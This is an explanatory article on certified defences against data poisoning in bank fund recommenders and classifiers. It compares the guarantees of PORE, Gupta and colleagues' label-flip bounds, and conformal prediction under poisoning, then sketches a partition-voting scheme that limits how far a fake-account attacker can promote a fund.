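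PORE's guarantee is weakest against an attacker trying to promote a particular fund, the kind a bank most needs to worry about. Even if nine of the original ten funds stay on a list, the promoted fund can take the remaining place. Jia and colleagues therefore claim protection only against untargeted attacks and leave a limit on promotion to future work. Their calculation also assumes clean starting data, so a bank whose records are already poisoned can't rely on the resulting numbers.

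However, the guarantees assume a very powerful attacker who knows the whole system and whose fake users can rate every film. In a smaller dataset, one such user could add 1,682 ratings, equal to 1.7% of the genuine ones, but a fake bank customer has to pay for each purchase. Jia and colleagues expect that limiting the number of ratings per fake user would give stronger guarantees.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which cites PORE, extends certificates to models that learn from networks and addresses attacks that inject new nodes. In a recommender like LightGCN, a fake customer would be such a node.

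### How many labels can change before one decision does

The bounds for recommenders concern added accounts, but an employee may be able to change existing labels. For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits on the minimum number of label changes needed to reverse one decision.

The lower limit comes from dividing the training data into small parts, finding the minimum number of label changes needed in each part, and adding these numbers. The sum can't exceed the true minimum, because a classifier that fits the whole altered dataset also fits every part. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the disputed case with the desired answer and training a classifier. If the classifier gives that answer, the upper limit is the number of original labels it gets wrong. Changing those labels would make the data fit the classifier perfectly, so the true minimum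 can't be higher.

On a dataset of 11,200 loan records, the average lower and upper limits were 111 and 3,548 changes, or 1% and 32% of the labels. On 80,136 census records, they were 87 and 2,542. These wide ranges leave a lot of uncertainty. The lower limit for the census data was zero in most cases but above 500 in 5% of them, so its average depends on a few cases.

A bank cannot treat any number of altered labels below the lower limit as safe, because the limit assumes a classifier that fits every altered label. Ordinary training accepts some errors, so fewer changes may be enough to reverse a decision. For example, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the victim's model found sets of labels to change for 60% of the loan cases. These sets averaged 42 labels, well below the average lower limit of 111. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different cases and retraining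 on the changed labels produced the desired answer only 46% of the time.

The method may be more useful for checking individual decisions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone who disputes a decision could examine the labels that would reverse it if changed. A bank could verify those records first.

### Certified sets of answers

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee, which is that the set of possible answers a model outputs contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a bank wants to predict which fund a customer will buy next and be right 90% of the time. It takes 99 past purchases that it didn't use for training and notes the probability the model gave to the fund each customer bought. If the tenth lowest of these probabilities is 0.12, the set for a new customer contains every fund with a probability of at least 0.12. The new customer's purchase is equally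 likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

False records can corrupt the model or this threshold. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses attackers who alter the features of at most k of the past records used to set the threshold. A simple way to allow for three altered records is to use the seventh lowest probability instead of the tenth. At least ten of the original probabilities were at or below the original threshold, and the attack can have moved at most three of them, so the seventh lowest can't be above that threshold. The sets then still contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, but they may be larger than necessary if there is no attack.

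Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also allow the attacker to add and delete records and to poison the training data. They divide the training data into separate groups and train one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a group based on its contents, so adding a record doesn't move any others. An answer's score rises with the number of models that vote for it.

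They divide the records used for the threshold in the same way, and each group produces its own set of answers. With ten groups and a 90% target, an answer enters the final set if at least eight of the ten sets contain it. A fund in all ten sets is dropped only if it disappears from at least three of them. Because one added, deleted or relabelled record affects only one group, two such changes can't remove it. Changing a record's features counts as a deletion and an addition, since the altered record may land in another group.

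This method can certify that an attacker can't add a particular fund to a customer's set, which is closer to what a bank needs to protect against targeted promotion. The 90% guarantee applies to clean data, and the certificate covers changes to individual sets. Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on images, and a bank would have to check whether each group had enough data to learn from. If the groups are too small, the sets may contain too many funds to help anyone choose.

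A guarantee can also depend on feedback that attackers influence. According to an abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website, researchers have hardly studied how coordinated users might exploit the "Not Interested" clicks that some recommenders use to keep unwanted content below a proved limit.

### Which bounds could a bank use?

The results count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

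| Result | What the attacker's budget counts | What it limits | Main difficulty for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Share of records | Accuracy that any method can guarantee | Assumes the hardest mix of customers |
| Van Roy and Yan | Share of accounts | Average distortion across products | One fund can take most of the damage |
| Resnick and Sami | Number of accounts | Net harm to predictions | Customers give little feedback |
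| Yu and colleagues | Fake votes per item | Number of bad recommendations | A fund's quality takes time to judge |
| Jia and colleagues | Number of accounts | Loss of original recommendations | A promoted fund can still enter the list |
| Gupta and colleagues | Number of changed labels | Existence of a classifier that fits the altered data | Ordinary training doesn't fit every label |
| Scholten and Günnemann | Number of changed records | Changes to a set of answers | Each model has less data |

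A bank already checks identities, so it could allow one account per verified person, or treat all of a person's accounts as one customer. This would make bounds based on the number of accounts much more useful. The bank would still have to estimate how many people an attacker could recruit, and the guarantee would not hold if the estimate were too low.

PORE would fit such a bank best if the aim were to stop an attacker from disrupting its recommendations. It works with any type of recommender, and its guarantee covers a set number of fake accounts. If the bank trained each recommender on a sample of 500 of its 29,090 customers, and an attacker added 29 fake accounts, about 60% of the samples would contain no fake accounts. The Van Roy and Yan bound would also hold, but only if the bank used a linear recommender. The influence limiter's bound would hold too, but the limiter would ignore many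 honest customers who never respond to enough products to earn influence.

If a bound is based on the number of records, limiting the number of accounts would not be enough. In FAR-Trans, 29 accounts with average activity would make up about 0.1% of the transactions. If each made 1,000 small purchases, they would make up about 7%, above the Kearns and Li limit for a 5% error target. The bank would therefore also need to limit how much each customer's records count in training.

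Obscure funds would still be exposed. If 0.1% of the customers in FAR-Trans owned a fund, 29 fake buyers would double its apparent number of owners.

Training separate recommenders on separate groups of customers could provide the missing limit on promotion. Suppose the bank used a fixed rule to divide its customers into 200 groups of about 145 people and trained one recommender on each. Every recommender would vote for ten funds based on a customer's purchases, and the customer would see the ten funds with the most votes. An attacker with 29 accounts could corrupt at most 29 recommenders, so the promoted fund could gain at most 29 votes and the tenth fund on the list could lose at most 29. If the promoted fund started more than 58 votes behind the tenth, it couldn't reach the top ten.

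This follows from the same vote argument, but neither Jia and colleagues nor Scholten and Günnemann test it on a recommender. Each recommender might perform poorly because its group would have only about 1,900 transactions. The guarantee would also not cover a fund already close to the top ten. The bound would cover both invented customers and real ones whom an issuer pays to buy its fund, provided the bank included them in its estimate of 29. It would not cover an employee who can edit the records of customers in every group.
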